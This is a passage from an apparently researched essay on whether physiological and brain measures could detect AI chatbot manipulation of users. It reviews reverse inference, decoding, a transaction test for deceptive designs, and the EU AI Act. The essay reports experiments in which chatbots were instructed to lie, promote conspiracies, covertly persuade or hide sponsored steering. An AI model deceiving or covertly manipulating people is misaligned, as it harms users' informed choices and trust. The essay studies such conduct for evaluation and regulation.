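With the less selective response, the recording raises the probability of manipulation from 10% to only 16%, so an investigator who accused the chatbot would be wrong about five times out of six. The more selective response, with a Bayes factor of 7, would count as moderately strong evidence, but most users who showed it would still not have been manipulated. The probability would reach 90% only if the response occurred in fewer than 1% of unmanipulated users.

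The probability of manipulation after either response is higher when the base rate is higher. If the chatbot manipulated half of its users, the two responses would raise that probability to 64% and 88%. But nobody knows the base rate for real chatbots, and it probably differs greatly between a tutoring program and a salesperson's assistant.

Testing many people doesn't solve the problem either. With the less selective response, a chatbot that manipulated 10% of its users would produce the response in 43% of all users, compared with 40% for a chatbot that manipulated nobody. A company with thousands of volunteers could detect that difference, but it would then have to rule out every harmless cause, such as livelier writing or a better bargain.

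### From sweat to feelings

Poldrack notes that behavioural data have the same problem, and so do signals from the rest of the body. Psychophysiologists, who study how bodily signals relate to mental states, had analysed this problem before brain scanning became common. In 1990, John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary classified bodily responses by whether one mental process or several could produce them, and by whether the relationship held only in certain settings or everywhere.

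| | Holds in certain settings | Holds everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Several processes produce the response | Outcome | Concomitant |
| One process produces the response | Marker | Invariant |

An experiment normally establishes only an outcome, meaning that the body responded when researchers induced a particular mental process in their laboratory. To show that the response is a marker in Cacioppo and Tassinary's strict sense, researchers must also show that nothing else produces it in that setting. They can safely infer the process from a marker in the same setting, or from an invariant in any setting.

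When the user is sitting still in a cool, quiet room, skin conductance is close to a marker of arousal, but it is far from a marker of any particular feeling. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, skin conductance and pupil size mostly track how aroused people are, while facial muscle activity and heart rate give more information about whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Even together, these measures are not enough to identify pressure or guilt, because unpleasant arousal could be either of these, or annoyance at a slow website.

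An investigator could more easily infer an emotion from a bodily response if each emotion had its own bodily pattern. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this idea the fingerprints hypothesis. In the classical version, each emotion has a single pattern, and differences between occasions are noise. A looser version allows the pattern to vary as long as it stays typical enough to identify the emotion. The rival theory of constructed emotion holds that "fear" names a varied set of states that needn't share any bodily pattern, so someone's heart might race in one frightening situation and slow in another.

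In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) combined 202 studies of responses controlled by the autonomic nervous system, such as sweating and heart rate. Many of the measures changed during emotions, but not in patterns that clearly distinguished one emotion from another.

This is strong evidence against a fingerprint that works for everyone. It doesn't rule out patterns that are consistent within one person or one setting, because a meta-analysis averages over people and settings. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* provides some evidence that patterns of bodily response vary with emotion. Healthy older adults watched five short film clips meant to produce different emotions, and certain combinations of bodily responses occurred more often during some clips than others. Everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness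 or boredom may have contributed to the differences. Even if the result holds up, finding that a combination is more common during a sad film isn't enough to make it a reliable test for sadness.

Manipulation is harder to detect than sadness because it isn't a single feeling. Each of the three signals most often proposed for detecting its effects would require more than one inference to link it to manipulation. For example, a jump in skin conductance at a discount offer's deadline may reflect pleasure at the saving. Wider pupils may reflect hard thinking, but an investigator should expect nearly the opposite if manipulation works by damaging a person's reasoning.

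Theta waves at the front of the head are ambiguous in the same way. They strengthen with mental effort, but also when people make a mistake, feel torn between two responses or meet something new, such as an unfamiliar procedure for deleting an account. A user with strong theta waves might be struggling to resist the chatbot or just checking its arithmetic.

Using several sensors helps less when they respond to the same process. In the invented example, two independent responses that each had the lower selectivity would together raise the probability of manipulation from 10% to 25%. But skin conductance and pupil size both follow arousal. If they rise together only because of arousal, the second sensor adds almost no evidence of manipulation, and the probability stays near the 16% that one response gives.

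### When the task is known

Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, answered the critique by proposing that researchers calculate a brain area's selectivity within a single task. A count across a whole database includes experiments on tapping fingers and recognising faces, which are irrelevant if everyone in a study is reading sentences. A brain area that looks unselective overall may be quite selective when people are reading.

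Poldrack accepted the analysis and said that he and Anthony Wagner had made a similar point in 2004. He objected that, in practice, researchers rarely have earlier data from nearly the same task and usually turn to reverse inference when they don't know what to expect. In his view, Hutzler had shown that reverse inference works under conditions that researchers seldom meet.

Researchers studying chatbots could meet some of those conditions by seating everyone in the same cool room, showing the same offer on an equally bright screen and asking for the same decision. This would remove heat, light and movement as causes of the response, and might lower the share of unmanipulated users who show the response from 40% towards 10%.

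But to measure either rate, researchers would need to know who had been manipulated. Scientists studying fear can threaten volunteers with a mild electric shock, and those studying effort can make sums harder. No agreed task produces manipulation as dependably. The trial of a manipulative assistant by Sabour and colleagues probably comes closest. In its emotional scenarios, the manipulative assistant accounted for roughly 30 extra moves towards a harmful option per hundred cases, but some people would have moved that way anyway, so nobody can tell which moves the assistant caused.

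If the participants had worn sensors, the researchers could have compared the two groups' average responses. But they could not have calculated selectivity, because they had no way to sort individual recordings into "manipulated" and "unmanipulated". A fixed task makes the setting uniform, but it does not show which recordings belong in which category.

### Comparing two explanations

Edouard Machery instead proposed a weaker inference. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani's *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, he recasts reverse inference in terms of likelihoods, the probabilities of the data under each hypothesis. The researcher asks whether a response is more probable under one explanation than under a specific rival, and so doesn't need to estimate how common either process is, which is one of the hardest numbers to find.

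A jump in skin conductance suggests that the user felt hurried by the deadline rather than that she calmly brought forward a planned purchase. But it may not show whether she felt hurried or was excited about a bargain. The result therefore depends on which explanations the investigator compares, and a company and its critics would presumably choose different ones.

Philosophers have also disputed whether likelihoods are enough. Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a blog post, objects that someone who hunts for a close fit can easily find a rival hypothesis with a much higher likelihood. For instance, the hypothesis that something was bound to make this user sweat at exactly that second fits the recording perfectly, because it was made up to fit. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, argues that likelihoods can still guide comparative beliefs,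 even without well-founded starting probabilities. That seems right, provided investigators name the rivals before they look at the data. But a comparative belief may be far from enough to conclude that manipulation occurred. In the invented example, the response always favours manipulation over its absence, yet manipulation remains improbable.

A dispute about pain shows that comparison can be difficult even with a large database. In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to study the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the brain that researchers had linked to pain, conflict and several other processes. Neurosynth automatically records which words papers use often and where they report brain activity. They compared pain-related terms with three other groups of terms and found that activity in the region had the strongest statistical association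 with pain. They concluded that this activity was selective for pain.

Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, rejected Lieberman and Eisenberger's use of it. He objected that their main comparison included only three alternatives to pain, so a process they had left out might have fitted better. They had also checked more than 3,000 other terms, however. His objection to their statistic was more serious. They had compared Z-scores, which measure how clearly an association differs from zero. A weak association can have a high Z-score if enough studies support it, just as a large poll can detect a tiny lead. Lieberman and Eisenberger said in their defence that they had wanted only to test whether the evidence supported a reverse inference. Yarkoni replied in *Still not selective* that this misunderstood the task, which requires the probability of the process given the activity.

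Yarkoni concluded that activity in this region during a particular study reveals "almost nothing" about whether someone was in pain. Calzavarini and Cevolani consider his wider pessimism premature, because scientists haven't agreed how to compare explanations. Some choose the explanation that is most probable after the recording, while others choose the one whose probability rose most, and the two explanations can differ. In the invented example, the more selective response raises the probability of manipulation from 10% to 44%. This strongly supports manipulation by the second standard but not by the first, because manipulation is still less likely than not.

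Neurosynth would be even less use for manipulation. It counts words, and in a scientific paper "manipulation" nearly always means something the experimenter changed.

Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, recommends an alternative that does not require selective brain areas, which is to compare two theories that disagree about whether two conditions involve different mental processes. For example, psychologists disagree about whether remembering the details of an event and finding something familiar draw on two processes or on one process of varying strength. In one experiment, Henson and colleagues found that an area towards the back of the brain was more active when people remembered studying a word, and an area at the front was more active when they just knew they had seen it. He took this as support for two processes.

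Henson then suspected that the frontal area might reflect people checking an uncertain memory. In a second experiment, the area was most active when people were unsure of their answer, regardless of whether they judged the word old or new. Henson uses this result to stress that such inferences depend on which theories are being compared. His method might show that honest and manipulative chatbot replies engage different mental processes in users, but researchers would still have to find out what those processes were. In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, Max Coltheart warns against the "consistency fallacy" of treating data as support for a theory merely because they are consistent with it.

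### Decoding whole patterns

A pattern of activity across the brain might identify a mental process better than activity in any single region. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* describes the amygdala and the insula as involved in fear and disgust, but neither necessary nor sufficient for them. It looks instead for brain-wide patterns that distinguish emotions across many studies.

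The usual method is called decoding. Researchers scan people doing different tasks, label each recording with the task, and train a program called a classifier to predict the task from the recording. Each recording may contain measurements from 10,000 to 50,000 small cubes of brain tissue, and the classifier learns how much weight to give each measurement. The researchers then test it on new recordings, typically from a person whose data they left out of the training.

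Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* describes a famous experiment by Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong. People looked at stripes tilted in one of two directions while a classifier learned which patterns of activity in the visual parts of the brain went with each tilt. They then looked at both sets of stripes superimposed and paid attention to only one. The classifier identified the attended set with nearly 80% accuracy, although the picture on the screen was the same whichever set they attended to.

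Decoding is a real advance because someone reasoning from a single brain region has to borrow assumptions about its function from other experiments, whereas a classifier compares patterns within a single experiment. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* therefore presents decoding as a step towards "principled reverse inference". Decoding also produces an error rate, which the article about swing voters did not include.

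Base rates still matter. If only 10% of users had been manipulated, a classifier that correctly identified 80% of manipulated users and 80% of unmanipulated ones would be right about just 31% of the users it flagged.

A classifier may also fail outside the experiment it was trained on. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* found little evidence that classifiers trained on narrow sets of tasks generalize to new laboratories, experimental designs and groups of people. One remedy is to train on far more varied data, so Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) combined many experiments in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*. They also had to account for the overlapping activity that different processes often produce. Tor Wager and colleagues had already trained a neural signature of physical pain in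 2013, but they could produce pain on demand by applying heat.

### What a classifier has learned

Weiskopf rejects the principle that if a classifier can distinguish brain activity during two tasks, the tasks must involve different mental processes. Classifiers use any information that improves their accuracy, whether or not it relates to the mental process being studied. For example, if people press different buttons in the two tasks, a classifier may learn to recognise the finger movements.

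Decodable information about a mental process is widespread in the brain. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* cites a study that could decode the processing of rewards and penalties from 30% of the cubes of tissue measured, in virtually every major part of the brain. It is very unlikely that all these areas carry out that processing. Many probably just receive its results or change along with it.

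Researchers also cannot simply inspect a classifier to see what information it uses, because the most accurate version can give the least dependable picture. In one analysis that Weiskopf describes, changing a single setting lowered accuracy from about 72% to 50% but made the map of which regions mattered more repeatable across runs.

Knops and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish leftward from rightward eye movements, using activity in an area near the top and back of the brain. They then applied it, unchanged, to the same people doing arithmetic. It classified 61% of additions as rightward movements, but only 49% of subtractions as leftward ones, which is no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that the area contributes to both eye movements and arithmetic. If so, someone who saw only the "rightward" pattern couldn't tell whether the person was looking to the right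 or adding.

Weiskopf thinks decoding can still be useful. He separates inferences that explain how the brain carries out a process from inferences that only predict whether the process is occurring. He suggests that a neural signature of deception might be highly predictive, and useful as legal evidence, even if it doesn't track how the brain forms an intention to deceive. By the same reasoning, a regulator could use a reliable signature of manipulation without understanding the process behind it.

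A purely predictive signature works only as long as the accidental clues it relies on still accompany manipulation. Suppose researchers train a classifier on brain responses to a manipulative shopping chatbot and an honest one, and the manipulative one sells more courses. The classifier might learn the brain activity that accompanies deciding to buy. It would score well on that pair of chatbots but wrongly flag an honest chatbot with an excellent offer as manipulative. To notice the mistake, the researchers would have to test the classifier on honest chatbots that sell well and manipulative ones that sell poorly.

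Researchers would also need labels to train a classifier for manipulation. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes how researchers usually begin with categories such as anger and fear, choose films or music they expect to produce clear cases, and then train a classifier on the responses. Training the classifier doesn't test whether those categories were good ones. A classifier for manipulation would likewise inherit its builders' definition.

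### Inferring manipulation

Each of these replies works better for the steps of influence than for manipulation as a whole. Researchers can produce arousal by startling people, effort by giving them harder problems, and reading by asking them to read. They can then measure how often a response occurs with and without each of these, keep the task fixed as Hutzler recommends, or train a classifier. But they have no dependable way to produce manipulation and no agreed way to recognise it in a particular person, so they can't yet calculate how selective any response is for manipulation.

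Machery's reply would probably help an investigator most, because disputes about one customer are often between two specific accounts. A user may say that she missed the renewal notice, while the company says that she read it and didn't care. If an accurate eye tracker shows that her gaze never went near the notice, the recording is expected if her account is true and very improbable if the company's is. It therefore favours her account, however many customers miss such notices. Skin conductance will seldom favour one account so strongly.

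Other evidence can also raise the starting probability. Poldrack gives the example of a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who inferred from brain activity that emotion affects judgements about moral dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others. People also took longer to approve of such personal harms than to reject them, whereas in impersonal dilemmas they took longer to reject the harm. Together, the two findings support the inference better than brain activity alone. If the language company's records made it 50% likely that the deadline had manipulated a given user, the less selective response in the invented example would raise this to 64%, and the records would have contributed much more than the sensor.

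A recording can also suggest explanations worth testing. Calzavarini and Cevolani call this weak reverse inference and distinguish it from strong reverse inference, which gives a reason to accept an explanation. One group used Neurosynth for weak reverse inference about the striatum, a deep brain structure known mainly for its role in reward and movement. The search unexpectedly linked part of the striatum to working memory and arithmetic, a link other scientists could then investigate.

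Investigators could similarly use bodily responses to decide which parts of a long conversation to examine. With the less selective response in the invented example, reviewers who read only the conversations of users who showed the response would find manipulation in 16% of them, compared with 10% if they chose conversations at random. They would also miss 30 of the 100 manipulated users, so they couldn't assume the remaining conversations were free of manipulation.

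## Can any response separate manipulation from honest persuasion?

Even a perfect sensor might be unable to detect manipulation, because manipulation may depend on facts outside the person wearing the sensor, as it does under several definitions. Similarly, a forged banknote is a forgery because of who printed it, so examining the paper won't expose a perfect copy.

### Two users and one deadline

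One evening, a shopping chatbot tells Anna and Beth that their half-price offers on a language course end that night. Anna's offer does end, but Beth's will still be available next month. Both believe the chatbot, feel hurried and pay €50 instead of the usual €100. Suppose their eyes, skin, hearts and brains also respond identically. The chatbot has deceived only Beth, but no recording of those responses would show which of them it deceived.

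If the two cases differ only in whether the deadline is real, and neither user can tell, every response has a selectivity of exactly 1. Researchers can often improve a measure's discriminant validity by refining the instrument, but no measurement of the user, however precise, could separate these two cases.

The same problem arises for definitions based on what the influencer cares about. On Klenk's account, a seller who would have invented a deadline if necessary is manipulating customers even when the announced deadline is real. But those customers read the same true sentence as a more scrupulous seller's customers. People's interests can also differ without affecting their responses. Two people may feel equally pleased with the offer, although one will finish the course and the other is about to start a job that leaves no time for it.

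This argument shows only that responses to honest and manipulative messages need not differ; sometimes they may. Sellers who invent deadlines may tend to write pushier messages, and pushy messages may make people sweat. A sweat sensor could then identify false deadlines somewhat better than chance. But it would be detecting pushiness, which anyone can see in the text, and it would miss false deadlines in calmly written messages.

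Experiments with conspiracy theories suggest that the problem extends beyond imaginary twins. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. On average, it substantially shifted people's beliefs in the direction it argued. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against it. Treating feeling well informed as a sign of honest persuasion would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which group had been persuaded honestly.

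Large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against the conspiracy than when it argued for it. That difference does little to show whether a particular person was manipulated, because many people change their minds a lot for bad reasons. Instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, so the useful difference was in what the chatbot wrote.

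### If manipulation bypasses reasoning

The objection is weaker when manipulation is defined by what happens in the target's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues hold that honest, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny. If they are right, a manipulated person and an honestly persuaded one reach their decisions differently, even if they decide the same thing. That difference presumably involves the brain, so an instrument could in principle detect it.

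This is the best reply defenders of bodily measures have, but it needs a lot of evidence. Researchers would first need an independent way to tell whether a person's reasoning was engaged. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo popularised a method that gives some people strong arguments for a conclusion and others weak arguments for the same conclusion. The strong arguments are far more persuasive to people who are thinking carefully, but the two sets work about equally well on people who aren't. If users bought the language course as readily for a silly reason as for a good one, they weren't responding to reasons.

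Researchers would then have to find a bodily response that accompanies this insensitivity and test it on honest and manipulative messages that are equally effective and equally exciting. The honest set should include messages that people sensibly accept without much thought, such as a pharmacist's advice to take a pill with food. If the response also appeared with these messages, it would indicate only that people weren't thinking hard, which is often harmless.

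Behavioural experiments can already test part of the reply without sensors. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied a chatbot's approach across groups to find out why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Its first study had about 1,300 participants. The only change that made a credible difference to the effect was telling the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Roughly halving the length of its responses made no credible difference, and neither did warning people that the AI would try to persuade them.

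These results indicate that people were persuaded mainly by the facts presented, and that the effect didn't depend on hiding the persuasive aim. They are therefore evidence against both bypassed reasoning and hidden influence as explanations. An investigator could test the shopping chatbot in a similar way, by removing the deadline from some conversations and disclosing the chatbot's sales target in others.

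Even so, a test of whether people respond to reasons can't show whether those reasons are true. Beth, for example, reasons sensibly from what she believes. A marker of bypassed reasoning would at best identify manipulation that works by rushing, exhausting or distracting people. It would miss a lie that the target believed and thought through.

### The transaction test

Bogliacino and colleagues test whether a design makes people choose against their own preferences, so they don't have to infer what anyone is thinking. In the first task of their transaction test, the researchers measure how much money a product feature is worth to each person. In the second, the person chooses between a version with the feature and a cheaper version without it.

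The person should pay for the feature if its value to them, *M*, is greater than its extra price, *p*, and decline it if *M* is less than *p*. Any other choice is inconsistent. For example, somebody who values data protection at €4 and can have it for an extra €1.50 gives up €2.50 of value by choosing the cheaper version.

People make inconsistent choices even on well-designed pages, so the number of inconsistent choices on one page is weak evidence of manipulation by itself. The researchers randomly assign people to a plain page or the page under investigation and compare how often each group chooses inconsistently. A design fails the test if it raises that rate.

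Their first experiment used 7,430 people in six European countries. Participants chose between two entertainment packages, one of which sold their data to third parties. The researchers set the prices so that the package with data protection was better by €2.50, based on each participant's earlier valuation. Participants earned €5 if their choice was consistent with that valuation and 50 cents if it wasn't.

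Among people encouraged to take their time, deceptive patterns raised inconsistent choices from 38% to 47%. Hiding the data terms behind three dots had the largest effect, about 12 percentage points. An emotive label promising shows "you'll love" added 6 points, and the same label with a picture matched to the person's gender and extroversion added 10, but the difference between these two was not statistically significant.

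Stated valuations can be unreliable, so in a second experiment, with 409 people in Italy, the researchers told participants what each feature was worth to them and paid them accordingly. They also tested two versions of the same emotive design, a coloured button with a label beginning "Selected for you!". One version promoted the package that sold people's data, while the other promoted the package that protected their data and was always the better buy.

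| Page | People who chose the worse package | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36 of 99 | 36% |
| Data terms hidden behind dots | 79 of 100 | 79% |
| Emotive design promoting the worse package | 55 of 103 | 53% |
| Emotive design promoting the better package | 22 of 107 | 21% |

After adjustment for details such as package order, the emotive design raised inconsistent choices by 18 points when it promoted the worse package and cut them by 15 when it promoted the better one. An ordinary test of effectiveness would have flagged both versions because both changed what people chose, whereas the transaction test flags only the version that left people worse off by their own standards.

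The transaction test improves on measuring effectiveness alone, but it measures only one thing that might make influence manipulative. It comes closest to Barnhill's condition about self-interest. Bogliacino and colleagues stress that the two emotive pages share the same "manipulative" technique. On an account such as Klenk's, the helpful page could still be manipulative, even though the technique is used for the customer's benefit. A clumsy but honest page could also fail the test just by confusing people.

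It can also separate Anna from Beth. Suppose a fortnight to compare courses is worth €10 to each of them. Anna's offer really ends, so waiting would cost her €50 and she is right to buy tonight. Waiting would cost Beth nothing, so by buying tonight she gives up something worth €10 to her and gains nothing. They make the same choice and their bodies respond in the same way, but only Beth's choice goes against her preferences. To see this, the researcher has to know whether the offer ends, which is a fact about the company.

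The first experiment also provides evidence against the idea that deceptive patterns bypass reasoning mainly by triggering snap decisions. Half of the participants lost money for every second they spent choosing. If the idea were right, this time pressure should have made the patterns more effective, but they raised inconsistent choices by about 5 points among hurried people, compared with 9 among the others. Asking people to confirm their choice on a separate page made no significant difference to either group, although a pause should have weakened the patterns.

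Bogliacino and colleagues conclude that their data don't support an explanation based on impulsive thinking, but that may be premature. Haste alone had raised inconsistent choices on the plain page to 45%, which, as the researchers suggest, left fewer people for the patterns to mislead. Still, the most powerful pattern in both experiments withheld information, which can mislead people who are calm and attentive.

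### Where the transaction test fails

The transaction test can be used to judge a design, but not to determine what happened to a particular user. In the second experiment, 53% of people chose the worse package on the harmful emotive page, compared with 36% on the plain one. If the emotive page led nobody to a better choice, about two-thirds of the bad choices on it would have happened anyway, and the test can't show which ones.

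Averaging can also hide harm. Bogliacino and colleagues describe a new offer that suits most customers, though habit would keep them from switching to it. Making the offer the default would help these customers and harm the minority it didn't suit. The design would pass the test because inconsistent choices would fall overall. That may be a reasonable policy, but a customer in the minority could still complain that the default had taken advantage of her inattention.

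The test also assumes stable preferences, which is a more serious problem for AI. Bogliacino and colleagues argue that this assumption is usually safe for deceptive patterns, because a website that sneaks in automatic renewal isn't trying to make users want it. Chatbots often do try to change what people want. A user might value the language course at €40, chat with a chatbot for ten minutes and then pay €50 for it. She may have learned that the course includes weekly lessons with a teacher, or the chatbot may have flattered her about a talent for languages that she doesn't have. In both cases, her choice conflicts with her earlier valuation.

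Asking for her valuation again after the conversation wouldn't help, because she would probably say €60 in both cases. An investigator would have to read the conversation and check the chatbot's claims to tell whether she had learned something or been flattered.

Political and moral beliefs are even harder to assess because they have no price. If a chatbot persuades someone to support a higher minimum wage, no earlier valuation can show whether the new opinion is right or wrong. Researchers evaluating AI systems have therefore had to use other reference answers, some of which are much better suited to detecting manipulation than others.

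### What current evaluations count as the right answer

One approach is for the researchers to decide in advance which choices are bad for people. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, each hypothetical scenario offered one option labelled optimal and three labelled harmful. The harmful financial options included a product that didn't exist, and the harmful emotional ones included blaming oneself. In financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, which still leaves a large gap.)

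Paying for a product that doesn't exist is bad by almost any standard. But one of the emotional options labelled harmful was venting, which some people might reasonably prefer to the recommended coping strategy. On those emotional questions, the researchers' values determine which options count as harmful. A transaction test would have used the participants' values instead, although it's hard to see how to price talking to a friend.

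Random assignment avoids this choice of values. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue, and a computer secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others. If people chose them much more than 20% of the time, the promotion must have been the cause.

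People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when an ordinary search engine placed sponsored books near the top. A chatbot that only displayed them first raised this to 26.8%, which was not a significant increase, while one instructed to persuade raised it to 61.2%. It did this partly by adding warnings about other books or giving them flat, perfunctory descriptions. It rarely made up facts, so a fact-checker would have found little to object to in most conversations.

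Only 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, this fell to 14.6%, but the chatbot's success rate also fell, to 40.7%. When the researchers labeled the books "Sponsored" and warned people about them beforehand, the success rate was 55.5%, not significantly lower than without the label.

Salvi and colleagues therefore have a stronger reference answer for whether the chatbot steered people than for whether it manipulated them. On the hidden-influence account, most of the people who noticed nothing are good candidates for having been manipulated. The labelled condition is much harder to classify, because the chatbot used nearly the same tactics after disclosing its aim. It is also unclear whether people ended up with books they didn't want. Between 30% and 39% of participants in each condition kept their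 book when offered a dollar instead, with no significant differences between conditions. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, this share fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasive conditions, which means roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds.

Other evaluations use change in belief as the reference answer. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people sought everyday advice from a chatbot and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Some chatbots had a hidden aim that served their owner, such as making the user depend on AI. Others had a hidden aim meant to help the user, such as encouraging a healthy balance, and the rest had no hidden aim.

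The researchers then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation and deception in text. The scores for dishonesty and manipulative tactics did not correlate significantly with how much beliefs changed. Only a general rating of persuasiveness did, and its correlation was just 0.14. Shen and colleagues rightly add that this doesn't mean the methods are bad at detecting manipulation and deception. A chatbot can try to manipulate someone and fail, and a good argument can change a mind without any manipulation, so a measure that predicted belief change perfectly would show how effective a message was, not whether it was manipulative.

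They also found that language models given the conversation and the user's starting belief predicted changes in belief with correlations of about 0.38 to 0.46. To have incremental validity, skin conductance or EEG would have to improve on these predictions, which cost almost nothing to produce.

For political views, a more demanding reference answer is what people conclude after careful discussion. Shen and colleagues describe DeliberationBench, by Luke Hewitt and others, which tested chatbots' influence on 4,088 Americans' views of 65 policy proposals. It compared the changes with those in deliberative polls, where people receive balanced information and discuss it before giving their opinions. The chatbots tended to move people in the same direction as the polls did. This is reassuring about the overall direction, but a chatbot could lead someone to the same conclusion by lying.

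Large experiments on AI persuasion often don't try to separate honest from dishonest influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in conversations with 6,923 people. The study measured the change in people's agreement with a policy, relative to a non-political chat. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers held AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that AI's advantage came from the amount of information it gave, and a persuader can use information honestly or dishonestly.

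Manipulation can be less effective than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to chatbots for eight weeks. Some people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

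On the hidden-influence account, the covert chatbot is more likely to have manipulated people, yet the open conversation had about ten times the effect. The size of an effect can therefore be a poor guide to manipulation. The comparison doesn't show that covert arguments are weaker word for word, because the policy may seldom have come up in the covert conversations. The covert group's shift of 0.034 standard deviations would also be almost impossible to detect in any individual. Someone picked at random from that group would hold the chatbot's view more strongly than someone picked at random from the ordinary group only about 51% of the time.

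Developers have begun to run such tests. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the methods behind results published with Gemini 3 Pro, and they note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also mention manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models. The DeepMind team uses separate reference answers for process and outcome. It measures process by counting manipulative cues, and outcome by comparing the chatbot's effect with that of the static cards.

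Keeping cues and outcomes separate is sensible because they turned out to be only loosely related, but both have gaps as reference answers. A list of cues won't catch a chatbot that steers people by only faintly praising the alternatives, as the book-selling chatbots did. The measured outcome depends on how persuasive the comparison cards are, and in the health studies, which presented them as reviews from a focus group, they were unusually effective. A chatbot given a goal but no instruction to manipulate was less likely than those cards to strengthen people's existing preferences, but it may still have influenced them.

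None of these evaluations used a bodily recording as its reference answer, and their reference answers came from different sources. The experimenters arranged the random sponsorship and the chatbot's hidden instructions themselves, so they know both with certainty. Researchers could use such facts to test a sensor, for example by recording people's responses to the persuasive bookseller, the neutral one, and an openly enthusiastic one whose recommendations were honest and equally successful.

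### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulative AI since February 2025. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, published that month, Article 5's main rule on manipulation applies only when all of its elements are present. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique, through the distorted behaviour, to the harm. Lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy, falls outside the ban under the guidelines.

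| What an authority must show | Evidence that bears on it most directly | What a bodily recording could add |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system's outputs, instructions and training, and a record of what appeared on the screen | Signs that people's brains processed something they didn't consciously notice |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Company documents for the aim; tests of understanding for the effect | Gaze data showing that people missed important information |
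| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | A randomised comparison with a version that lacks the technique | Little, because a recording doesn't show what the person would have done otherwise |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Financial losses, medical evidence or other records of harm | Possibly support for a medical finding of lasting distress |

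A separate rule bans AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It requires materially distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but not a subliminal or deceptive technique. A company's data on whom it targeted, and why, would be far more useful evidence here than the heart rates of the people it reached.

Physiological and neural measures are most clearly useful for detecting subliminal influence. Laboratory studies have recorded brain responses to words that flashed by too quickly for people to report seeing them. If an AI system hid words in a video this way, EEG could help show that viewers had processed them, but not whether the words changed anyone's decision. Ordinary chatbot replies stay on the screen for as long as the user likes, so such evidence would rarely apply to them.

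The words "aim or effect" also mean that an authority doesn't need to measure impaired judgement in customers if internal documents show that the company set out to impair it. If the authority relies on effect instead, a recording of stress or arousal is weak evidence, because people can make informed decisions while excited or worried. Asking customers what they thought they were buying addresses the legal question more directly.

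Experiments are least able to establish the harm. Akbulut and colleagues considered it unethical to inflict significant harm on participants, so they measured small and harmless outcomes, such as giving up part of a bonus. An authority would have to argue that these outcomes imply larger losses outside the laboratory. The transaction test has the same limitation, although it can quantify the loss. In the second experiment, hiding the data terms cut average earnings from 4.1 points to 2.9.

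The false deadline on the language course would probably fall outside Article 5, because paying €50 too early is hardly significant harm for most people. Consumer law is better suited to it. Under the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, the question is generally whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The transaction test came from that question. But false deadlines are on the EU's list of practices that are always unfair, so Beth's lawyer would only need to show that the offer was still available the next day.

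## How other bodily markers fared: pain and lie detection

Doctors usually have to rely on patients to say how much something hurts, and interrogators can't see whether a suspect is lying. Both have long wanted a bodily measure that doesn't depend on what people say, and supporters of the ground-truth view want the same for manipulation. Researchers have made much more progress with pain than with lies, largely because they can cause pain when they need it and control its intensity.

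### A signature trained on heat

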